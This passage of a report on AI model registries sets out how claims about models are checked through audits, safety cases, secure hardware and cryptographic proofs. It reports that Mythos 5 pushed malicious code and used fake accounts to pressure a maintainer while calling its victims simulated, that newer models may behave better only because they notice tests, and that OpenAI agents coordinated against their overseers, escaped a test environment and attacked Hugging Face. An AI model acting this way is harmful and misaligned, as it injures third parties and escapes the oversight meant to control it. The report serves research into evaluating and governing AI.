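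Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the behaviour appeared in 9 of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5 (about 21%) and in 1 of the 79 runs that used other models (about 1%). An assessment based on only five runs of Mythos 5 would have had about a 30% chance of missing it.

AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

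AISI then rebuilt the situation as a simulation to find out why the model had done this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 again often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The researchers also asked the model directly about the same situations, and it frequently attacked even where it answered that an attack would harm real people.

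This matters for registries because asking a model what it would do is an easy way to fill in a risk assessment. M's developer could get responsible answers to a thousand questions about hacking and still learn little about what M does in the middle of a long task. The result is strongest for Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes in its reasoning that nothing is real.

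Like all such experiments, the replay has the weakness that its people were simulated, and the model may have detected this. But the model behaved in much the same way in the original incident, which involved real people, so it is hard to dismiss the replay as an artefact.

AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on 23 October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but they disagree about why newer Claude models attacked less, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training. The other is that the newer models are better at noticing a test, and they did say more often that they were being tested. A registry could fairly record a lower risk for the newer models if training is the reason, but if test awareness is the reason, their lower attack rate in tests is weak evidence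 of how they behave elsewhere. The published attack rates can't show which explanation is right, because either would produce the same fall.

### Outside reviews of risk reports

No single experiment can confirm a risk assessment, so an outside check has to examine the whole argument. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, did this for Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, a pilot published in October 2025. The report covers the risk that a model's own misaligned actions, rather than a criminal's use of it, contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not fully negligible. METR, which could read material that Anthropic had removed from the public version, agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

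METR reached a similar verdict in 2026 on the report for Claude Opus 4.6, but warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew then that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic found the transcript only in August. METR could still have been right about the level of risk, but reviewers who work from a developer's evidence will miss whatever the developer has missed, unless they can search the records themselves.

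Reviews can also change how a developer tests. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to estimate what a determined attacker could do with it. METR and other outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent. A review after release is much less useful, because the developer can change the report but cannot take back the weights. A registry should also record which recommendations the developer rejected and why, because "reviewed by outside experts" would be accurate even if the developer had ignored them all.

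METR's investigation of the 2026 incidents has broader terms. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. METR can therefore look for incidents that Anthropic has not reported, which addresses the problem with the Opus 4.6 review. Preparing for the investigation had already exposed the fourth incident. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

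Such reviews take specialists weeks or months, so a registry could not commission one for each of 2,000 entries. It could reserve them for the most capable models and ask the developers of other models for a narrower set of facts. A separate problem is that reviewers who depend on a developer for access may not be fully independent of it.

### Safety cases

A review is easier if the developer has already set out its whole argument. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms for decades. A safety case starts with a main claim, which is divided into smaller claims that would together establish it. Those are divided in turn until each one rests on evidence that somebody can examine.

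M's developer might begin by claiming that "M, offered through our service with filter version 12, will not make a successful attack on a hospital noticeably more likely". It could support this in two ways. In an inability argument, the developer would claim that M cannot provide enough help even without refusals, relying on the 40 tasks and the effort made to elicit M's abilities. In a safeguards argument, it would accept that M might be able to help, and rely on tests of the filter, the security of the weights and how quickly staff respond to misuse. The choice affects how long the case remains valid, because publishing the weights later would invalidate the safeguards argument but not necessarily the inability argument.

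The developer should also list what findings would invalidate each claim, because a rating of "low risk" alone doesn't specify what should trigger a new assessment. For the filter, this could be a published method that gets past it more than 5% of the time. The registry could then require a new assessment when such a method is published, instead of waiting for the next scheduled update.

Some claims in a safety case are easy to test. Suppose M's developer claims that it can stop M's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An inspector could give the order without warning and time the response. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what M could do in that time, and the developer should argue this separately in the safety case.

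Safety cases can also give false comfort. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the document was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer that wants to release a model on a fixed date could easily make the same assumption about its model. The developer writes the case, chooses the evidence and usually decides whether the case is good enough. The format makes weak steps in the argument easier to find, but somebody who is free to reject the argument still has to look for them.

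The full document would often be too sensitive to publish in a registry, since it may describe weaknesses in the safeguards. The public entry could give the main claim, the model and filter versions it covers, the date, and the conditions that would invalidate the claim. Officials could read the rest. Such an entry would be much more useful than the two words in M's entry.

### Reach, records and consequences

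An outsider can check only some parts of a risk claim. If M's weights are public, a competent team can remove its refusals, repeat the hacking tasks and try harder than the developer did. If M is available only as a service, the team can attack its filters, although the developer may close the team's account for trying. Either way, the team cannot see which threats the developer considered or which alarming results it left out. Even with every document, the team could show only that the developer's judgement was badly supported, because calling a risk "acceptable" is a decision about how much danger to accept.

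An outsider can sometimes prove that a risk rating is too low, for example by using the model to complete an attack that the developer called impossible. Confirming that a rating is right is far harder.

Anthropic could find the January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. A registry should require developers to keep the test logs from each risk assessment, the exact version tested and the filters in use at the time. An assessment's conclusions go out of date much sooner than these records do. With better tools, a model that failed a hacking test in January can pass it in June with no change to its weights, and a new trick can suddenly make a filter ineffective.

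A false "low risk" rating can do far more harm than a wrong benchmark score, and most of that harm may fall on people who have never heard of the model. The PyPI package reached 15 systems whose owners had no part in any AI test. A rating that is too high can also do harm by keeping a useful model from hospitals or from the engineers who defend them against attacks. But that mistake is easier to correct, because a developer can run more tests but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

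## What a signed or attested record proves

A developer can edit its test logs before an official asks to see them. Cryptography can make such edits detectable, and some newer tools can also show that a particular computation took place. These methods are less useful for checking whether a registry entry is true, which is what the registry's readers care about most.

In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue for standard machine-readable records of AI risk and distinguish two properties of such a record. Integrity means that nobody has altered the record since its author signed it. Truthfulness means that the record matches the world, for example that the developer ran the evaluation on a fair set of questions. If M answered 315 questions correctly but its developer signs an entry that gives 73%, the entry is false even though it has integrity.

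Wasi and colleagues' sample record, for an invented CV-screening system, contains a hash of the model, a hash of an outside audit report and the name of a signing key. It also lists the licence of some training data as "mixed". A reader could use the hash to confirm that an audit report is the one the record refers to, but could not find out which licences "mixed" covers. Wasi and colleagues accept this, and call the record a "minimum verifiable baseline rather than a truth oracle".

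### Signatures and public logs

A digital signature uses two keys, one that M's developer keeps private and one that it publishes. To sign M's entry, the developer's software computes the entry's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the entry. If someone changes 73% to 78% in the signed entry, the check fails.

A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key signed this exact text. The reader still has to trust that the key belongs to M's developer and that nobody has stolen it. Signatures would be useful on open hubs, where strangers re-upload other people's models and cards. They also make it hard for a developer to later deny writing a claim. But they don't show that the claim is true. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a signed receipt from an AI company as "a statement by the party whose cheating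 we want to detect".

A developer can also sign two different entries, one with 73% for customers and one with 63% for an official, or replace an old entry and backdate the new one. An append-only public log makes this harder. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries but cannot change old ones unnoticed. The operator's software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Any change to an old entry changes the root. In a log of a million entries, a reader needs about 20 hashes to confirm that M's entry is included, since 2^20 is roughly a million.

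The log shows that the entry existed by a certain date and that nobody has removed it. A dishonest operator could show officials one log and customers another, so outsiders have to compare the root hashes they receive. If a registry made developers declare their tests in advance, the log could hold those declarations too. But a developer could still run tests without logging them, and a false entry would remain in the log.

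### Bills of materials made during training

Developers normally write their statements about training data after training. A neutral platform could make the record during training, which leaves the developer fewer chances to edit it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this and produces a bill of materials, a structured list of everything that went into a model.

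An engineer uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings, but cannot run any other code on the platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and lists the software it used and a hash of every input and output. It signs this list with a key that the engineer never holds. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check a file against the signed list.

Making the bill adds little time to training. In tests on one computer with a consumer graphics card, it took about 0.4 seconds each time, while training took between 13 and 231 seconds. The platform reliably detected changes to the files it had recorded. Hashing would take longer for a model like M, but still not long compared with a large training run. If M's 8 trillion tokens take up about 32 terabytes, one machine that hashes a gigabyte per second would need about nine hours.

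The prototype's restrictions are a bigger obstacle than its cost. It accepts only standard classification and regression jobs in one framework, TensorFlow, because an engineer who could run arbitrary code could also falsify the record. Developers of frontier models write their own training software and would probably refuse to hand their data and weights to an outside platform. The prototype also signs everything with a single key, so anyone who stole it could forge a record for any model. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest giving each organisation its own keys and storing them in secure hardware.

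For M, such a bill would prove that training used files with certain hashes, so the developer could not later swap or omit one. But if an engineer uploaded pirated novels under the name "licensed_books", the platform would still hash the file and sign the list. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned or biased data in a valid format would also pass. If the engineer started from an existing model, the bill would list that model's hash but not its earlier training. The proof of training data described earlier needs no neutral platform, but a verifier has to repeat parts of the training.

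### Model M's score in secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a secure enclave, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software the enclave is running. The attestation relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip, and on certificates in which the manufacturer vouches for the chip's public key.

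*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run a benchmark in an enclave so that the developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights.

1. M's developer and an auditor agree on the software that will manage the test, and one of them starts an enclave with it on a rented computer.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a report that contains the new public key and hashes of the software in the enclave.
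3. Both parties check the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. If anything differs, they send nothing.
4. The developer encrypts M's weights so that only the enclave can read them, and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the 500 questions and the scoring code.
5. The enclave hashes the weights, questions and code, and runs the test. M answers 365 questions correctly, and only the total score leaves the enclave.
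6. The chip signs a statement that links the three hashes to the score of 73%. The enclave sends the statement to a public log and shuts down, which erases its memory.
7. A reader who sees 73% in M's registry entry downloads the statement. The reader's software checks the signature and the hashes of the enclave's software, and confirms that the hash of the weights is the one in the entry.

If every check succeeds and the hardware is sound, the file with that hash got 365 of those 500 questions right under that scoring code, so the developer could not have invented the number. The hash of the code also fixes the prompt, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, but readers can judge these choices only if the auditor publishes the code.

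Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves could not use a graphics chip (GPU), which made the test slow and expensive. They report that 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. They describe the overhead as 2.2 times the cost of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure compares ordinary processors without the enclave to a GPU. Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU.

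They also had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while the 16-bit version scored 58.9% on the GPU with a different context size. Both scores can be correct, but a registry that listed the attested score for the 16-bit model would understate its performance by about seven points. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the enclave also do the compression and sign a statement linking the two files. The statement would prove which model the compressed version came from, but not that the two perform alike.

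GPUs with their own enclaves have since removed most of the computing overhead. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first test in this kind of hardware of one organisation's private, frontier-class model on another's secret questions. They ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud, using a reserve set of questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before. A pilot in 2024 had used GPT-2 and five rows of data. They put the computing overhead below 5%, citing NVIDIA. Legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computation.

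The test did not fully meet the seven steps. Part of Google's code was proprietary, and the auditor, a non-profit called AVERI, agreed to go ahead without inspecting all of it. Outsiders could not rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system to check its hash. Google built the model, ran the cloud, and used its own service to sign and verify the hardware attestation report. There is no sign that anything went wrong, but a reader who distrusts Google would gain less from this attestation than if three separate organisations had those roles.

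M would also be too large for that set-up, because its 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can also encrypt the links between GPUs, so a protected model can be spread over several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, after changes to software and settings, protected models ran almost as fast as unprotected ones. The largest models have trillions of parameters, and Trask and colleagues say testing them will take whole clusters of protected machines.

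### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to benchmark scores. Software translates the model into a list of equations that describe its operations. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on each question, and computes a proof that weights with this hash satisfy every equation. A reader can check the proof in seconds without seeing the weights, and making a false proof that passes would take an impossible amount of computing.

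Computing a proof used to be impractically slow for language models. South and colleagues tested a model with only 250,000 parameters, and each token took 2,781 seconds to prove. At that speed, proving 500 one-word answers would take 16 days, and M has 280,000 times as many parameters.

Proving has become much faster and cheaper since then. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an early system for larger models, at 388 seconds for one run of Llama 2 7B. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, for 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request. It also describes FlashProve, a system that Anthropic released at about the same time for a 400-billion-parameter model.

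| System | Model | Time to compute the proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds per run | Yes |
| Solberg's Sable | Qwen2.5 32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1 second for about 111 tokens | Yes |

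Producing a proof on ordinary processors is still slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Large with 16 tokens of text took almost nine minutes.

FlashProve works on blocks of 1,024 tokens and by default proves one token of output per block, which suits a multiple-choice test. One H100 would need about 77 minutes to prove Maverick's answers to 500 questions that each fill a block. Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, while M might use all 70 billion, so M could take five or six hours. A registry could accept that computing time for an important claim. About 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a private model's weights, so for now Sable suits open models.

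But both systems prove results about a slightly different version of the model, which uses only whole numbers because GPU rounding varies. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 32B scored 81.8% on MMLU, against 83.2% for the original, and the two versions' top-ranked next token matched at only 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. If M's developer proved a score for such a version but sold the original, the proof would not apply to the model people use. The developer could avoid this by selling the whole-number version. Solberg's software for running that version reached 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit format when handling 32 requests at once.

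Song tries to prove what companies actually run by checking random pieces of the normal computation against a tolerance. The guarantee is weaker, because with the default settings a company could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. The method took 450 seconds of GPU time for a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

A reader of a zero-knowledge proof need not trust a chip maker, but must trust the cryptography and the software. Anthropic has computer-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but has only tested the programs that run it. Similar proofs exist for training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 131 seconds for the steps it covers on a 512-token sample with a 13-billion-parameter model, whereas M was trained on 8 trillion tokens.

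### What an attested 73% leaves open

A flawless attestation of M's 73% score would not show whether M had seen some of the questions in training. Secret questions are the best remedy, and enclaves make them reusable because the developer never sees them. Even then, a model may do better on the secret questions because it trained on the published part of the same benchmark.

Enclaves could also stop a developer from testing ten variants and reporting only the best score. This requires that the test questions exist only inside the enclave, so the developer cannot practise on them in private, and that the enclave automatically publishes every result. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the result goes to a public log. In the one by Trask and colleagues, the two parties agree beforehand who receives it, so they could keep a disappointing score private.

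Customers also need to know that the company serves the weights it tested. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in an enclave too. The enclave would hash the weights at the start, stop if the hash differed from the attested one, and sign every answer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar commercial service from Microsoft Azure, which publishes which versions of the model, the software and the system prompt are approved. This covers more than a hash of the weights does. If a company offers nothing similar, customers have to rely on statistical comparisons such as model equality testing.

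South and colleagues suggest a check that takes less computation, in which a customer picks an earlier answer and challenges the company to prove that the tested weights produced it. If a company used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, 30 random challenges would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^30). The company might still escape detection if the cheaper model happened to give the same answer as M, and passing a challenge proves nothing about the other answers.

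An attestation cannot show that a benchmark is worth running. South and colleagues write that an attested evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Secrecy makes bad benchmarks harder to notice. OpenAI's engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tasks and hidden tests. Readers cannot do this when the questions never leave an enclave, so they have to rely on the auditor's judgement.

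The same limit applies to the other two statements about M. An enclave could attest that M completed 3 of 40 hacking tasks, but not that the tasks resemble real attacks or that the remaining risk is "low". It could attest that a program searched a dataset for 10,000 pirated books and found none, but not that the dataset contained all of M's training data, unless the training had left a reliable record.

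### Whom the reader still has to trust

Wasi and colleagues argue that with attestation, regulators would need to trust only "the integrity of the verification chain", not the developer. This chain consists of the hashes, signatures and outside checks that connect a claim to its evidence. M's developer can enter any number in a form, but it cannot make an uncompromised chip sign a score that the enclave did not compute. Auditors can rerun a test on files with the same hashes, so they can prove that a score is false rather than merely dispute it. Wasi and colleagues concede that bad inputs can still produce bad records, but they expect lying to become much harder.

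Song replies that secure hardware only moves the trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Schnabl and colleagues list several published attacks on enclaves. The risk is greater if M's developer owns the computer, because some attacks require physical access. Similarly, anyone who steals a signing key for logs or bills of materials can sign false records that look genuine.

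Trask and colleagues answer part of this objection. A cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to break the guarantees, and it can't use the chip's closed firmware to target one customer because the firmware is the same for all of them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on chips from several makers, so that readers can choose which maker to trust. This makes the score more credible, but it also makes the model's weights and the test questions more likely to leak, since a flaw in any one of the chips could expose them.

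Moving trust to another party is still worthwhile if that party has less to gain from a false result. A chip maker earns almost nothing if M's entry shows 73% instead of 63%, and it would risk its whole secure hardware business by helping to fake the score. The benefit shrinks when one company fills several of the roles, as Google did.

Even with a signed or attested record, readers often have to trust the same party as before to label the inputs correctly. Somebody has to state that the file with a given hash is the 500-question benchmark, or that a folder of novels is licensed. An auditor can supply the first label, since the auditor wrote or chose the questions. The second normally comes from M's developer, and no chip or proof can show whether a licence is forged or forbids commercial use. A person has to read the contracts and contact the publishers to find out.

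## Who can check independently, and with what access

Independent verification is a check by someone who neither built the model nor gains from the result. If a government inspector, a newspaper reporter and a consultant hired by the developer all read Model M's data contracts, they might reach different conclusions even if they were equally skilled, because they depend on the developer to different degrees. Readers can judge a checker's independence by asking who chose the checker, who pays, who controls access to the model and its records, and who decides what the public sees.

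### Four tests of independence

Who chooses the auditor matters even if every auditor is honest. Suppose M's real score is 63%, its entry gives 73%, and each auditor has a 70% chance of noticing the error. If the registry assigns one auditor at random, the false score has a 30% chance of staying in the registry. If the developer can try three auditors and submit a report from one that found nothing, the chance rises to 66% (1 − 0.7^3), assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent.

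Developers can influence auditors more directly through payment, access and publication. An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. A developer that controls access can hand over only the logs that reflect well on it. If it can also veto publication, readers will mostly see favourable reports.

The table gives typical arrangements, though individual contracts differ.

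| Checker | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Who controls access? | Who decides what the public sees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator hired by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Often the developer, by contract |
| Government institute | Government, but developers can decline | Taxpayers | Developer, by agreement | Institute, within the agreement |
| Regulator with inspection powers | Government | Taxpayers or a levy on companies | Regulator | Regulator, within secrecy rules |
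| Academic or journalist | Nobody, they choose their own subjects | Universities, grants or readers | Developer, except for public material | Academic or journalist |

Hired evaluators are in the weakest position to check independently. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues reviewed outside assessments of leading developers as of December 2025. Most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some developers mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, so readers could not ask them for details.

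Academics and journalists have the most freedom but usually the least access. Public access is sometimes enough, as it was for the researchers who tested commercial Llama services. Public records can also help. For *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica reporters obtained the risk scores a commercial program had given more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county, then searched court records for new charges over the next two years. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk label. The reporters did not need permission from the company, which disputed their analysis.

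Government institutes such as the UK's AISI don't depend on developers for funding, but they generally need a developer's consent to test its model before release. A developer that disliked one report could cooperate less on the next. An institute may also have to investigate itself. AISI both set up the test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people and wrote the incident report.

A regulator with the power to demand records comes closest to passing all four tests. It can still check the records badly, as New York City's reviewers did with the audits of hiring software.

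### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, each plant hired its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator.

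Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years. The other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
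- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a non-compliant plant as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

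Emissions from the plants under the new system then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose once the regulator knew their real emissions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. The fixed fee was also higher than plants typically paid, which may have allowed more careful work. But the experiment is still unusually strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires them, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random.

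An AI registry could copy this design by assigning M an auditor at random from an approved list, paying the auditor from a fund that all developers contribute to, and having a second team repeat a fifth of the checks. Repeat checks should work well for the 73% score, since a second team can rerun a benchmark much as Gujarat's technical staff could measure a chimney's emissions again. They would also work for a search of M's training data if both teams had the same files. They would work less well for "low risk", because two honest auditors could disagree about that, and the registry could not then treat disagreement as a sign that one had been lenient.

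### Credit ratings, Boeing and the shortage of experts

McKernon and colleagues would keep the registry inside government, with as little outsourcing as possible, and cite two cases as warnings. US regulators relied on private agencies such as Moody's and S&P to judge the risk of bonds, which contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated some safety certification to industry, and investigators later blamed shortcomings in Boeing's certification for a series of crashes and technical failures.

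Both arrangements fail the tests of independence. The bank that issued a bond usually chose and paid the rating agency, and could ask a rival for a better rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. At Boeing, the people who certified parts of the aircraft on the FAA's behalf were Boeing employees. These cases are good evidence against letting a company choose and pay its checker, but weaker evidence against outsourcing in general, since auditors in Gujarat became much more truthful while still working for private firms.

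McKernon and colleagues also argue that officials who run a registry gain technical skills and can pass what they learn to the people who write AI policy. Outsourcing the work early, they say, would delay this.

The usual reply is that governments have too few skilled staff. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want the public to rely entirely on the government's expertise, capacity and speed. AI companies compete for the same experts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on how to implement California's AI law, discloses that one author now works at Anthropic and an adviser is at OpenAI. But another author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' filings, so governments can sometimes recruit such people too.

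A registry needs only enough experts to choose the auditors, repeat a sample of their work and recognise a poor report. This would take far fewer people than checking 2,000 entries in-house, although they would have to be good.

### What each kind of access can settle

Even an independent checker can establish little without access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three broad kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and internal calculations, and fine-tune it. The third kind covers information outside the model, such as its training data, its code and the developer's own test results.

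For M, different kinds of access would help with different statements.

| Access | "Scores 73%" | "Only licensed and public data" | "Low risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Rerun the questions, without knowing the exact version | Look for passages that M can recite | Attack the filters |
| API without safeguards | Little extra | Little extra | Repeat the 40 hacking tasks |
| Weights | Confirm the score of an exact file | Test whether M descends from another model | Fine-tune M to draw out hidden abilities |
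| Training and test records | Count discarded variants and look for contamination | Search the data and read the contracts | Find omitted tests and past incidents |
| Staff interviews | Learn of tests that nobody logged | Learn of sources missing from the records | Learn who had doubts and who overruled them |

Access to the weights would answer most of a buyer's questions about the score. An auditor needs the contracts to check the licences, because the weights would provide very little evidence about them. Checking the risk statement requires every kind of access in the table.

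Interviews mostly produce leads. If an engineer remembers a second dataset, the auditor knows which invoices and logs to request, though the engineer's memory doesn't prove that the developer used the dataset. Staff will probably speak more freely if their managers are out of the room and the developer has released them from confidentiality agreements.

An audit's findings also depend on who picks the records. Suppose M's developer has 1,000 test logs and ten of them show dangerous behaviour. An auditor who chooses 100 logs at random has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If the developer chooses the 100, it can leave out all ten. In either case, the auditor could truthfully write that they had "reviewed 100 test logs", so a registry entry that mentions an audit should also record who selected the evidence.

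Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access, since a leak of M's weights would let anyone run it without filters. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI model summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share. That would protect secrets, but the auditor would then depend on the model's output and on whoever set up the model. Secure hardware avoids some of these problems for benchmark tests, but not for contracts or interviews.

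### Assurance levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge one particular system, while those at the higher levels assume less and examine the whole company.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI in general.
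- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at its risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

No AI audit can yet rule out deception by a determined developer, so a model listed as "independently audited" in a registry may still have been misrepresented to its auditor.

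A registry normally has one entry per model, but Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead readers about the wider risk. An auditor might find that a model is well controlled even though the developer's staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. A model might refuse every harmful request in a chat but cause harm when a program combines many small requests. Or the public service might be secure while thieves can reach the model's weights through a poorly protected research server.

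Audit findings, like the claims in a good safety case, would include the conditions under which they hold and would lapse automatically when those conditions fail. A registry could mark the findings as lapsed only if the developer reported the change in conditions.

Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess AI or might do so under its proposal, so they could benefit from greater demand for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* nonetheless acknowledges that auditing can fail, citing Enron and Wirecard, whose financial auditors failed to stop their frauds. It also warns that auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients are not independent. It recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between audit and industry jobs. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

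Few frontier AI audits have taken place. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report among the first audits at AAL-1. METR has since reviewed another of Anthropic's risk reports and begun investigating the company's 2026 security incidents.

METR also investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. Narayan (2026) explains in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face. An audit that covered only OpenAI's released models would not have examined the model most involved.

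METR's inquiry used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). It also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR couldn't spend the credits on salaries, so the credits created less of a conflict of interest than a fee would have. But the inquiry still depended on them, and a related model might miss the same warning signs. Having another company's model analyse a sample of the same records would be a sensible precaution.

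### Whether anyone must check a filing

Voluntary audits cover only developers that agree to them, so it matters whether the law requires anyone to check what a developer files. The main laws differ sharply on this.

| Law | Must an outsider check? | Who chooses and pays the checker? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Not applicable |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Not applicable |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer does both |
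| EU, AI Act as amended in 2026 | Only for some high-risk systems, though the AI Office may inspect others | For required checks under the AI Office, the Commission assigns the checker and the company pays |
| China, generative AI rules | Yes, before launch, for services that could influence public opinion | The government does both |

#### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of certain risk assessments. The law doesn't require anyone to verify this information. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of an independent audit requirement among the law's weaknesses. A developer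 must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but it doesn't have to involve any.

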